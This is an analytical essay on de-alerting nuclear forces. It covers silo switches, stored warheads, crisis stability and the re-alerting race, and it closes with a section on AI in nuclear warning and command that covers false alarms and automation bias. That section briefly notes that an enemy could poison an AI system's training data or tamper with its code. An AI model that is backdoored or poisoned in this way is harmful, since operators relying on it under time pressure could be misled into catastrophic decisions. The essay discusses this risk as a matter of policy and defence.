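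Other proposals leave the silo usable but remove a part that the missile needs in flight, such as its guidance unit or the battery that powers it. Technicians could store the guidance units of American MX missiles inside the same silos. American submarine crews could do something similar at sea, but Russian crews cannot reach their missiles from inside the vessel. How long it takes to reverse the change depends mainly on where the parts are. Technicians would have to enter each silo, as they do to reset the switch, and then install and test the part. This would probably take at least several hours, or days if the parts were stored far away.

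In 1997 the United States wanted Russia to remove the warheads from missiles due for elimination. According to Blair and colleagues, Russian experts replied that Russia did not have enough storage for the warheads. They considered blocking the silo lids or removing batteries instead, or replacing the missiles' pointed nose cones with flat covers that would shelter the warheads but prevent flight. The equivalent for missiles carried on trucks would be to disable the launchers for at least a few hours, or to alter the garages, whose roofs slide open so that crews can fire from inside.

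### Warheads stored apart

Removing warheads from missiles, or de-mating, adds the most time. Blair and colleagues estimated that putting warheads back on a force of silo missiles would take weeks. Blair later proposed shortening this by storing the warheads close to the missiles. His plan would place 225 Minuteman warheads in otherwise empty silos beside 225 silos containing unarmed missiles. Each of 11 submarines would carry missiles in 11 tubes and their warheads in another 11. Returning these weapons to alert would take days to weeks.

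If all the warheads went to depots on land, re-alerting would take weeks to months. Blair considers depots the best protection against theft and unauthorised use, but a small number of depots would be a tempting target for an enemy who had secretly kept some weapons ready. He would therefore require an exact count of every warhead as a condition of this step.

De-mating also requires staff to know which weapons have warheads on them. In August 2007, almost 16 years after American bombers came off alert, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. The aircraft flew them to Louisiana, and 36 hours passed before anyone in the Air Force realised the weapons were missing.

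### Which errors does each measure block?

| Measure | Time to reverse | Launch on a false warning | Unauthorised launch | Hasty order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No launch on warning, hardware unchanged | Immediate | Blocked while leaders keep to the policy | Not blocked | Blocked only if it responds to a warning |
| Safety switch | 2.5 hours for the first missiles; half a day to four days for all | Blocked | Blocked from a distance, but not for someone inside the silo | Delayed by hours |
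| Blocked lid | Hours, or longer if the machinery is far away | Blocked | Very difficult without heavy machinery | Delayed by hours |
| Battery or guidance unit removed | Probably hours to days | Blocked | Requires the part and skilled technicians | Delayed by hours or days |
| Warheads beside their missiles | Days to weeks | Blocked | Requires access to both and the means to join them | Delayed by days or weeks |
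| Warheads in depots | Weeks to months | Blocked | Requires removing warheads from a guarded depot | Delayed by weeks or months |

Unauthorised launch is the hardest of these errors to rule out, and Karas warns that it could remain a risk even at low alert levels. The people assigned to re-alert a weapon might do so without permission. Deeper de-alerting measures would require more of them to take part and give others more time to notice.

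A leader can give a hasty order without any warning of attack. In August 1974, during President Nixon's last weeks in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to send any emergency order from the president to him first. He was improvising a delay that de-alerted weapons would have provided physically. The delay would have given the president time to withdraw an order and advisers time to object, though the order would still have been valid.

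These delays apply only to weapons that are off alert. Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert* calls for the United States and Russia to abandon launch on warning and to take 20% of their nuclear forces off launch-ready alert within a year. The missiles still on alert could launch as quickly as before, so in the first year the protection against false warnings would come almost entirely from abandoning launch on warning.

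### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union took many weapons off alert in the autumn of 1991. That August, plotters had tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Blair and colleagues, for three days the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch Soviet nuclear weapons.

On 27 September President George H. W. Bush ordered American strategic bombers to stand down. For decades, many of them had been ready to take off within minutes. Air Force crews soon unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons and put them in storage. Bush also ended the alert for 450 Minuteman II missiles in silos and for the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines. The main steps took only a few days. He also ordered the navy to remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships, attack submarines and aircraft.

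Gorbachev replied about a week later. He ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six missile submarines deactivated, promised to keep bombers at low readiness, and confined rail-based missiles to their bases. Over the following months, both countries moved thousands of short-range warheads to central storage.

Neither side waited for a treaty. Kristensen and McKinzie quote Bush's argument that negotiations would "only perpetuate these systems". They also recall that General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the order to take naval weapons ashore, although he had opposed this two years earlier because putting them back during a period of tension could send an exaggerated signal.

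The initiatives were quick partly because many of the weapons were already due to be retired. The Minuteman II and Poseidon missiles, for example, were due for elimination under START I, the arms reduction treaty the two countries had just signed. Karas would call this deactivation, the first step in disposing of weapons that a government no longer expects to need, whereas de-alerting keeps weapons available for use.

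The bombers are a better example of de-alerting because they stayed in service. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that they could once take off within 15 minutes and now need up to 24 hours, while Kristensen and McKinzie estimate that loading their weapons would take a few days. The B-1B lost its nuclear role in 1997, but the Air Force kept a plan to restore it within six months. Gorbachev's matching promise on bombers changed less, since the Soviet Union had never routinely kept armed bombers on alert.

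Both sides could still launch on warning after the initiatives. The newer American missiles stayed on alert in their silos and on Trident submarines, and many Soviet missiles also stayed on alert. The president had fewer weapons to launch in a hurry, and old missiles and loaded bombers could no longer cause an accident while on alert, but the time to decide after a warning did not change.

### Readiness in the nine nuclear-armed states

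SIPRI estimated that in January 2025 about 2,100 warheads worldwide were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Kristensen and McKinzie counted about 1,940 in 2012, including British and French warheads. The two estimates may use different counting methods, but they give no sign that overall readiness has fallen.

| State | Usual condition in peacetime |
|---|---|
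| United States | Silo missiles and some submarines ready within minutes; bombers without nuclear weapons on board |
| Russia | Most silo missiles, and some mobile and submarine missiles, ready within minutes; bombers without nuclear weapons on board |
| France | At least one armed submarine at sea; exact notice period not public |
| Britain | At least one armed submarine at sea, at several days' notice to fire |
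| China | Most warheads in storage, but some may now be on missiles |
| India | Most warheads probably in storage, but newer missiles and submarines may be changing this |
| Pakistan | Warheads probably in storage, apart from their missiles and aircraft |
| Israel | Warheads probably in storage; the government does not acknowledge having any |
| North Korea | Unclear |

The Russian entry is less certain than the American one. Russian commanders claimed in 2009 that at least 96% of their land-based missiles could be ready within "several dozen seconds". After talking with retired officers, Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that the true figure was 90% or more for the best silo missiles but only 15 to 20% for missiles on trucks. They also used data exchanged under the New START treaty to judge how many Russian submarines carried missiles. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University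 of Pennsylvania, notes that the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, so such estimates are now harder to check.

France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to support other European states. A larger arsenal does not in itself mean a shorter notice period.

Britain's notice period dates from its 1998 defence review, which replaced the few minutes' notice of the Cold War. The review rejected storing the submarines' warheads ashore because it considered this incompatible with a credible deterrent, so the missiles on patrol already carry their warheads. The government has not described any physical obstacle that would stop a crew from preparing the missiles sooner.

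China's practice has changed the most. Kristensen and McKinzie counted no Chinese warheads on alert in 2012, and a few years later the Union of Concerned Scientists described China's forces as "completely off alert". Those descriptions are now out of date. China has since built about 320 silos in three new missile fields, and in December 2025 the US Department of Defense estimated that it had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. The department also reported that China had made progress towards "early-warning counterstrike", which means launch on warning.

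A missile in a silo may not have a warhead on it. SIPRI counted only 24 of China's roughly 600 warheads as deployed in January 2025. If China intends to launch missiles from its silos on warning of an attack, it will have to keep warheads on at least some of them in peacetime, because mounting warheads stored in a depot would take far longer than the attacking missiles' flight.

By most accounts, India long kept its warheads and missiles apart, under different organisations. Its newer land-based missiles, such as the Agni-V and Agni-P, travel in and launch from sealed canisters. Opening a canister to mount a warhead in a crisis would be awkward, so it makes sense to attach the warhead before sealing the canister. SIPRI has suggested that India may keep warheads on these missiles in peacetime once they are in service. Missile submarines create the same incentive, since a crew at sea cannot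 collect warheads from a depot. A missile with its warhead attached may still need a code before anyone can fire it, so canisters alone do not show that India keeps weapons ready to launch within minutes.

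## Is lower readiness stable in a crisis?

Hours or days of delay protect a country from launching on a false warning. Critics of de-alerting argue that the same delay becomes dangerous when two governments expect war, because each may fear that the other will be ready first. This argument has strongly influenced officials in Washington. Kristensen and McKinzie recount that a Pentagon official told Congress in April 1999 that the de-alerting measures that outsiders could verify were also highly destabilising in a crisis. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy kept American missiles on alert for much the same reason, concluding that an adversary might attack before the United States had finished re-alerting.

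### The case against de-alerting

Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, give one of the fullest arguments that lower readiness is unstable in a crisis. A missile that can leave its silo quickly is harder to destroy on the ground, so taking it off alert makes an attack on it more attractive. Once a crisis begins, each side wants to re-alert first, and neither knows whether the other will stop at re-alerting. Bailey and Barish expect governments to prepare for this race in peacetime by practising faster re-alerting, perhaps in ways that reduce safety.

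They also object that warheads taken off missiles would probably sit in a few stores, which an enemy could destroy with only a few weapons. Putting weapons back on alert would look like preparation for an attack, so a president might hesitate and leave the country exposed. In their view, codes, guards and multi-person procedures already prevent accidental and unauthorised launches, and good warning systems protect against hasty ones.

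Critics often compare a re-alerting race to the summer of 1914. As Ford explains, German planners had to achieve their main objectives before Russia's larger army finished mobilising, so a Russian decision to mobilise gave Germany a reason to start the war at once. In a re-alerting race, the first state to be ready would also have an advantage. But Germany hoped to win its war, whereas a state that re-alerts first still has to destroy almost every enemy weapon to escape retaliation.

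### The arithmetic of a race

Suppose state A starts re-alerting in secret and is ready after T_A hours. State B notices after D hours, starts immediately and needs T_B hours, so it is ready at D + T_B. B is then exposed for

D + T_B − T_A

hours, or not at all if the result is zero or less.

Blair estimates a re-alerting time of 24 hours for the silo switches and submarine measures together. If both sides take that long and B takes 6 hours to notice, a figure assumed for illustration, B is exposed for 6 + 24 − 24 = 6 hours. Equal re-alerting times cancel out, so the exposure equals the detection time.

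| Situation | A ready after | B notices after | B needs | B exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal re-alerting times | 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Faster detection | 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| B can ready enough weapons to retaliate in 12 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Not exposed |
| A has secretly kept weapons ready | 0 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 30 hours |
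| A has secretly kept weapons ready; B's warheads are in depots | 0 hours | 6 hours | 3 weeks | 3 weeks and 6 hours |

Letting one state re-alert faster than the other shifts the exposure to the slower state. If B needs 18 hours and A needs 24, B is never exposed, but A would be exposed for 12 hours if B started secretly. Whatever re-alerting times the two states choose, at least one of them could be exposed for as long as the detection time. Karas therefore makes equal re-alerting capability one of his tests for a stable scheme. Equal capability would be hard to arrange between forces as different as the American and Russian ones, and Ford cites a Russian view that combining equal times with monitoring is "an almost insoluble task".

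The formula assumes that a whole force becomes ready at once. In practice crews would ready it gradually, which favours the defender, because an attacker needs enough weapons to destroy the other side's force, while the defender needs only enough to retaliate. With the safety switches, the first missiles could be ready after 2.5 hours and the whole force after 9.1. If A waits for its whole force, the sum for B's first missiles is 6 + 2.5 − 9.1 = −0.6, so B has some missiles ready about half an hour before A can attack with everything. Governments could widen this margin by staggering the measures, keeping a small part of each force hours from launch and the rest days or weeks away. B loses this advantage if A's first few missiles carry many warheads each, because A would not need to wait for the rest.

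Re-alerting a missile in a silo ends B's exposure only if B is willing to launch on warning, before the attacking warheads arrive, because the silo itself is no stronger. This supports the Union of Concerned Scientists' main reply that a country without rapid-launch options has no need to re-alert its silo missiles in a crisis and so no reason to race. The reply is weaker for other weapons. Bombers that disperse, submarines that leave port and mobile missiles that move into forests become much harder to destroy, so even a government that plans to ride out an attack would want to move them early.

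### How many weapons would survive?

A period of exposure is dangerous only if an attacker could use it to avoid serious retaliation. Kristensen and McKinzie doubt that an attacker could, and call the re-alerting race a "straw man". Using 2012 forces, they calculated that if one side took all its weapons off alert and the other attacked by surprise, about 88 American or 37 Russian warheads would survive in silos. They then used a Pentagon computer model to estimate that 37 Russian warheads fired at American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties.

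They also consider two imaginary countries, each with ten silo missiles that carry ten warheads each. An attacker needs only two of its missiles to aim two warheads at every enemy silo, which gives it a 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one missile survives, with enough warheads to hit ten cities.

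This calculation assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. A fault shared by all the attacking warheads could leave more missiles intact, while an attack that also destroyed the command system could leave nobody able to order the surviving missiles launched. A 60% chance of escaping retaliation might also tempt a leader who believes war is coming anyway. Ford gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders understood the risk of attacking the American fleet but compared it with the defeat they expected from economic strangulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that a rational enemy will be deterred whatever the alert level and that an irrational one will not care. A leader in Japan's position would be rational and might still attack, so the number of weapons likely to survive does matter. At the same odds per silo, the chance that at least one missile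 survives rises from 40% with ten missiles to about 92% with fifty.

Submarines at sea remove most of the danger for the United States, because a crew that an enemy cannot find can take a day to prepare its missiles and still retaliate. Bailey and Barish object that if the missing parts are on board, the delay is insignificant, and that if they are ashore, the submarine has to surface or return to port to get them, which lets an enemy find it. Blair's plan to store warheads in separate tubes on the same submarine largely avoids both problems, because he expects re-alerting the missiles to take days or weeks but not to require a trip to port.

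Russia has depended less on submarines. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that it had only two on alert at sea in 2012, and Karas regarded Russian submarines in port and mobile missiles in their garrisons as vulnerable. A race would therefore frighten Russia more than the United States. Blair would prefer both countries to de-alert together, but he suggests that the United States could go first, since this would reduce Russia's fear of a disarming strike and give it a reason to follow. Pakistan has no nuclear-armed submarines on regular patrol, so submarines cannot yet solve this problem in South Asia.

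Blair also argues that today's forces would race to raise their readiness in a crisis anyway. In 2008 about a third of American and Russian strategic weapons were on launch-ready alert, and both countries planned to ready many of the others if tension rose. Kristensen and McKinzie infer that if a re-alerting race would be destabilising in the future, it is just as destabilising now. This goes too far, because a country that is slow to load its bombers today still has hundreds of warheads ready to launch, whereas a country starting with everything off alert can count only on the weapons an enemy cannot reach. Their point does show that the Pentagon has been inconsistent in warning against re-alerting in a crisis while keeping spare warheads for that purpose.

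### Stored warheads as targets

The two camps disagree less about depots than the debate suggests. Blair also worries about hidden weapons, and he sets several conditions for using depots. Every warhead would have to be counted exactly, and all five of the older nuclear powers, perhaps the others too, would have to take part. States would need an agreed procedure for re-alerting. They might also need limits on conventional forces, because a country secretly preparing its nuclear weapons could use conventional ones to slow its opponent. The depots should be able to withstand a small nuclear attack. He suggests using 100 silos that were empty or due to close as the depots for the United States.

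His plan to store warheads beside their missiles would spread the weapons out, and he thought it was possible within one to three years. Each side would keep a reserve of 500 warheads, but an enemy would need 900 to aim two at each of the 450 American silos, half of which would hold missiles and half warheads.

Separating warheads from missiles would leave fewer usable weapons after an attack, because a missile is useless without a warhead. Suppose, as in the imaginary case above, that each silo has a 5% chance of surviving. A missile and the warhead beside it would then both survive 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 225 pairs survived would be about 43%. If the missiles kept their warheads, about eleven of the 225 would be expected to survive. Crews might match surviving missiles with warheads from other silos, but this would be slow and dangerous after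 a nuclear attack. The stability of Blair's plan therefore depends mainly on its submarines.

### Signals and existing safeguards

Bailey and Barish expect governments to rush into re-alerting, but expect an American president to delay it for fear of provoking an enemy. Both could happen in the same crisis if one government is cautious and another is reckless. Britain similarly warned in its 1998 defence review that sending a submarine to sea during a crisis could cause escalation, and that keeping warheads ashore could force a government into "earlier and hastier decision making".

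The Union of Concerned Scientists would leave silo missiles off alert throughout a crisis to avoid the signal that re-alerting them would send. Past practice also suggests that officials are willing to accept some risk of provocation. Kristensen and McKinzie note that re-arming the B-1B bomber for nuclear use would have been highly visible to Russia, yet the US Air Force kept a plan to do it. NATO also accepted long delays in readying its nuclear fighter-bombers, although Russia would probably notice preparations to raise their readiness again.

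The argument about existing safeguards is strongest on physical security. Bailey and Barish describe launch codes kept in safes that two Americans, or three Russians, must open together, and weapons that require further codes or mechanical steps to fire. They also cite General Eugene Habiger, then head of US Strategic Command, who inspected Russian storage sites in 1998 and judged their security "excellent".

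Blair replies that nobody can precisely estimate the protection against unauthorised launch, because the command systems are too complex and inspectors routinely find serious faults. He adds that the rule requiring two people to act together may no longer be enough against cyberattack. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes a related point using NASA's space shuttle. Before the *Challenger* explosion in 1986, managers put the chance of a catastrophic accident at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it near 1 in 100. The shuttle had two fatal accidents in 135 flights. This is a good reason to distrust an organisation's reassurance about an event it has never experienced, although it does not tell us how likely a nuclear accident is.

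Two-person rules and codes also don't stop a valid order based on a false warning. Habiger himself thought security was good, but in 2002 he still urged the Senate to find a way to take more weapons off alert and give leaders "more decision time in a crisis".

### What inspectors and satellites could see

Every version of the race depends on how soon one side notices that the other is raising its readiness. Satellites can see blocked silo lids, bombers being loaded, submarines leaving port and mobile missiles leaving their garrisons. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts that the safety switches would be harder to verify, and Bailey and Barish think verification would be virtually impossible even with constant, intrusive surveillance. Blair expects modest verification of the switches, which could build confidence over time, but little verification of changes to war plans and targets.

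Inspectors could learn more about warheads. The arms reduction treaties let inspectors count covered objects on the front of a missile without seeing their design, and the same method could confirm that a missile carried none. According to Bailey and Barish, inspectors would then have to follow each warhead from the missile to storage, and they still could not rule out duplicates hidden elsewhere. They would need continuous monitoring to make sure that nobody put a warhead back. In a crisis, the host government might treat the inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their access when the other side most needed their reports.

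There is no current system to build on, since New START has expired and American and Russian inspectors had made no visits under it since 2020.

Storing warheads far from their missiles is easier to see than flipping a switch, but it also makes cheating more valuable. A few missiles that A has secretly kept ready add little to the threat while B has hundreds of warheads on alert, but they might destroy most of B's warheads if all of them are in depots. B remains exposed for as long as it needs to re-alert. The bottom row of the table shows this case. Strict monitoring is therefore much more important for depots than for safety switches.

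Ford adds that good monitoring can speed up a race, because the sooner B learns that A is re-alerting, the sooner B starts. Poor monitoring may be worse, since each government would then be tempted to keep a secret reserve. In his worst case, both governments have cheated, each thinks the other has not, and one attacks. The other then retaliates with weapons the attacker did not know existed.

Monitoring would also produce false alarms, because repairs or an exercise might look like re-alerting. But leaders would have hours to telephone or send an inspector, because the missile would still need a day's work before it could be launched. Advance notice of exercises and repairs would help, as would the procedure Blair wants for any state that decides to re-alert.

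Karas judged the main proposals on verifiability, cost, survivability, equal re-alerting times and their effect on arms control talks. He found that none convincingly met every test. He acknowledged that how strictly to apply the tests depends on how much a government still relies on nuclear deterrence and how much it worries about accidents. His findings are a good argument against assuming that every delay is stabilising, but a weaker one for the existing alert levels, which he did not put through the same tests.

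### Crises in which readiness rose

Real crises offer some evidence of how governments react when a rival raises readiness, but they are few and differ greatly. Green and Long (2019), in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, accept that different sorts of nuclear crisis carry different risks, and advise caution about statistical findings that combine them.

In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested to President Nixon that Moscow might intervene on its own to help Egypt. The United States responded by raising its forces to DEFCON 3. According to later Soviet accounts, Soviet leaders chose not to respond with their own alert, and the Soviet Union soon accepted a UN force without superpower troops.

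A rise in readiness, then, does not inevitably start a race. But both countries already had missiles ready to launch, so the American alert did not create the sort of exposure that critics of de-alerting fear. The case also does not show that the alert made Moscow hold back, since Soviet leaders may never have intended to send troops. It does support Ford's smaller point that governments sometimes raise readiness because they want the other side to notice. However, Ford also repeats Blair's point that American intelligence apparently missed some Soviet alerts during the Cold War, which is a reason for caution about assuming a short detection time.

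India and Pakistan came close to war after gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001. India mobilised about half a million troops, but its main attacking formations took roughly three weeks to reach the border. Pakistan mobilised as well, and foreign governments had time to press both sides for restraint. The standoff lasted about ten months without becoming a war.

The delay gave diplomacy a chance, as supporters of de-alerting would expect. It also had the effect that Bailey and Barish predicted for nuclear forces, because Indian officers concluded that they had been too slow. In 2004 the army outlined a doctrine known as Cold Start, for launching limited attacks within days. Pakistan then developed a short-range nuclear missile, which it presented as an answer to such attacks. These changes involved conventional mobilisation and the nuclear response to it, so they are only indirect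 evidence about re-alerting. Neither government has published a reliable account of what it did with its warheads during the standoff, so the case cannot show whether storing them separately slowed the crisis or caused a hidden race.

The fighting in May 2025 moved much faster. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after an attack in Kashmir killed 26 people, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. That morning, after Indian strikes on Pakistani air bases, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister later said no such meeting had taken place.

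The announcement may have been a signal that involved moving no weapons, but public evidence does not establish whether crews on either side prepared any warheads. The conflict also lasted only four days, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in one long enough for re-alerting to finish. It does make Blair's concern about conventional forces more concrete, since strikes on air bases could, intentionally or not, damage aircraft or stores that a nuclear force depends on.

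None of these crises began with two states whose weapons were all verifiably off alert, so none directly tests the re-alerting race.

### Time across the whole crisis

Ford accepts that leaders need more time, but he thinks the debate covers only part of the time that matters. De-alerting lengthens the period between a warning and a possible launch. Its critics worry that it could shorten an earlier period, from the start of a crisis to the moment when a leader feels forced to take a step that looks like preparation for war. If a government with separated weapons re-alerted on the second day of a crisis, but with ready forces could have waited until the tenth, it would lose eight days of diplomacy and gain some hours after a warning. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that de-alerting would have so large an effect.

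Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, made a narrower argument for readiness when he told Congress in 2012 that land-based missiles give the president the most time to consider because they are prompt. He is right if the president is determined to launch before the enemy's warheads land, since each minute saved on launching leaves another minute for deciding. General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, considered that deadline the real constraint. A group he chaired proposed forces that would give leaders 24 to 72 hours.

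Ford (2010), in *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time*, proposes extending the time leaders have to decide past the moment when the first warheads are due. Leaders would keep the ability to launch on warning but be less likely to want to use it. A command system that could work after an attack would give them a real choice to wait out the attack before responding. Missile defences could stop a small accidental launch, and they might also let leaders wait out an ambiguous warning of a single missile, like the one caused by the Norwegian rocket of 1995.

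This approach avoids a re-alerting race because nothing comes off alert, but an unauthorised launch would be as quick as before, and a frightened president could still launch on warning. Missile defence may also shift the problem to another country. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported in 2016 that some Chinese officers wanted their missiles on alert partly because they feared that American defences and accurate weapons would prevent China from retaliating. A command system that can survive an attack does not threaten anyone's ability to retaliate in the same way. Blair also wants such a system, but he would use it to retire launch on warning, whereas Ford would keep that option as an extra deterrent.

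## Does AI in warning and command add decision time or take it away?

Lower readiness adds decision time by slowing the launch. AI could add time earlier, by speeding up the work between a satellite's first detection and the president's choice. In Blair's timeline for a land-based missile attack, that work takes ten minutes and leaves the president seven. Faster software would leave the president more time only if the government used the saved minutes for judgement and rivals did not respond by preparing to fire sooner.

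### Where AI could enter the command system

American nuclear command has used automation for about seventy years. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces it to the SAGE air-defence network of the 1950s, whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. By the 1970s, warning satellites relied on automatic pattern recognition to pick out a missile's exhaust from the background.

Sensor fusion combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture. Rule-based software already does some of this for early warning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would also find connections human analysts might miss.

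Attack assessment means working out whether an object is a missile and where it is heading. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. Other software could compare a launch's heat signature with those of earlier launches, or detect odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors is promising because several past false alarms began with faulty equipment.

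AI could also help staff plan a response. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that the command was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a 2025 conference that AI should find the fastest and safest route for sending the order from the president to the forces, since a human operator could not tell which of a hundred signal paths an enemy had compromised. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports both generals' remarks. Cyber defence is further along. In a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity was continuing, although the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses in general lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work.

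| Function | In use | In development or testing | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Rule-based software for early warning | Learned models for telling missiles from clutter | Wider fusion of satellite, radar and intelligence data |
| Attack assessment | Semi-automatic detection and tracking | Software that rejects false tracks | Signature comparison; finding faulty sensors |
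| Planning of options | No confirmed nuclear use | Decision-support tools at Strategic Command | Simulating an enemy's reactions during a crisis |
| Message routing | No confirmed use of AI | No confirmed nuclear programme | Choosing the safest path for a launch order |
| Cyber defence | Extent not public | AI for NC3 cybersecurity | Repairing links without waiting for an operator |

Published accounts of how much AI is already in NC3 seem to contradict each other, mostly because they differ on whether "AI" includes older rule-based software. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes nuclear command as off-limits to AI. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Yet the workshop participants said AI was already there. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI,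 so the learned models are mainly in projects around it.

### How many minutes could AI save?

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued in a debate reported by Breaking Defense that computers should do the pattern recognition and flight-path calculation so that people have more time for judgement. If, for illustration, AI cut assessment from three minutes to one and the briefing from six to four, the president would have 11 minutes to decide instead of seven. Hays expects that clearer warning data would allow longer conferences with more participants.

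AI would help most with an ambiguous warning. Two American warning crews once spent eight minutes on confusing data, and software that resolved it in three would have saved five. But a warning is usually ambiguous because the data are poor or unfamiliar, which is when software is least dependable.

Earlier detection would help less against ballistic missiles, because satellites already see the launch within about a minute. It could help more against stealthy cruise missiles, which might otherwise arrive without warning, if AI could find them in radar clutter. AI might also notice preparations days before an attack. That would give leaders much more time, but preparations are easily confused with an exercise or a precaution.

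Cotton's example of faster planning concerns a slower crisis. He said he would rather tell a president that options would be ready in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. That speed is useful if an attack is already under way. Otherwise, the hours of staff work also give the president time to reconsider, and faster planning would remove that time unless someone deliberately kept it.

Using AI to route messages would save seconds of the three minutes that Blair allows for checking the president's identity and sending the order. It could add more time indirectly by making the command system more likely to work after an attack. Hays recommends prioritizing that kind of resilience over speed.

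### When is an alarm real?

Faster assessment helps only if leaders know how far to believe the result. This depends on how often the system gives false alarms and also on how likely an attack was in the first place. The formula is

chance that an alarm is real = (d × a) / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

where d is the chance that the system detects an attack, a is the daily chance of an attack and f is the daily chance of a false alarm.

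A hypothetical warning system detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, or about one every three years. If the daily chance of an attack in peacetime is 1 in a million, we would expect one attack and about 1,000 false alarms over a million days, so only about 0.1% of alarms would be real. If the daily chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 in a severe crisis, about half of the same system's alarms would be real.

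| Daily chance of a false alarm | Alarm is real in peacetime | Alarm is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 0.1% | About 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1% | About 91% |

The bottom row assumes that AI cuts false alarms tenfold. Even then, a peacetime alarm is almost certainly false. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would barely change any of these numbers.

The crisis column is worrying because cutting false alarms could increase the chance of a mistaken launch unless leaders also become more cautious. Suppose a president would launch only if at least 90% sure that an attack was real. An alarm from the older system is never enough on its own to reach that threshold, so a false one causes no launch, but an alarm from the better system is enough. The better system gives a false alarm on only 1 crisis day in 10,000, but each one could start a nuclear war.

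The calculation also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times, but they might be, because both sides would be moving forces and interfering with each other's networks. If the older system's daily chance of a false alarm rose to 1 in 100 during the crisis, an alarm would have only about a 9% chance of being real.

Adding a second, independent sensor helps more than improving the algorithm. If two systems with the original figures must both raise the alarm, and their faults are unrelated, the daily chance of a joint false alarm is 1 in a million. An alarm during a crisis is then real 99.9% of the time. But if both feeds pass through the same AI model, and one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also appears on the second, the joint chance rises to 1 in 10,000 and the share of crisis alarms that are real falls to 91%. Combining the feeds could therefore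 weaken the check against separate sensors that exposed the NORAD errors of 1979 and 1980. Designers can avoid this by showing crews the original readings alongside the combined assessment.

### Training for an event that has never happened

Scharre, who once led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, opposed Mineiro in the debate. He asked what data anyone would use to train AI for nuclear war, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. Machine-learning systems tend to fail in conditions outside their training data, and he thinks a nuclear crisis is likely to cause such failures. Even self-driving cars, which have abundant data from real roads, occasionally make fatal mistakes.

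His objection applies more strongly to some tasks than to others. Software can learn what a rocket's exhaust or trajectory looks like from the many missile tests and space launches that governments have recorded, but there are no recordings of a mass nuclear attack accompanied by jamming and cyberattacks, and no sensor measures an enemy's intentions. Agahi also separates detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack. The president could receive a correct report that a missile is in flight and still not know whether it is a threat.

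Rare events make testing difficult too. If a system runs for n days without a false alarm, statisticians can be 95% confident that its daily chance of one is below about 3/n. To show that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years. Recorded and simulated data make testing much faster, but only for conditions that somebody recorded or thought to simulate. Any major software change would restart the count.

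Scharre's most troubling scenario is a system that works well for years and then fails in its first real crisis. By then its operators would have learned to trust it, because a good peacetime record worsens automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing such systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also warns that an enemy could poison the training data or tamper with the code. Neuman proposes keeping a human in the loop to deal with corrupted data, but a person with a few minutes and only the AI's summary might have no way to notice the corruption.

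### How the saved minutes could disappear

Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop welcomed a longer decision window, but others worried that it would shrink in practice. If an assessment arrives sooner and looks more certain, advisers may expect a decision sooner rather than use the saved time to deliberate. Agahi points to conventional war, where AI greatly reduced the time American forces needed for targeting in Iran in 2026. She cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of what can happen when staff do not adequately verify the intelligence behind AI-generated assessments.

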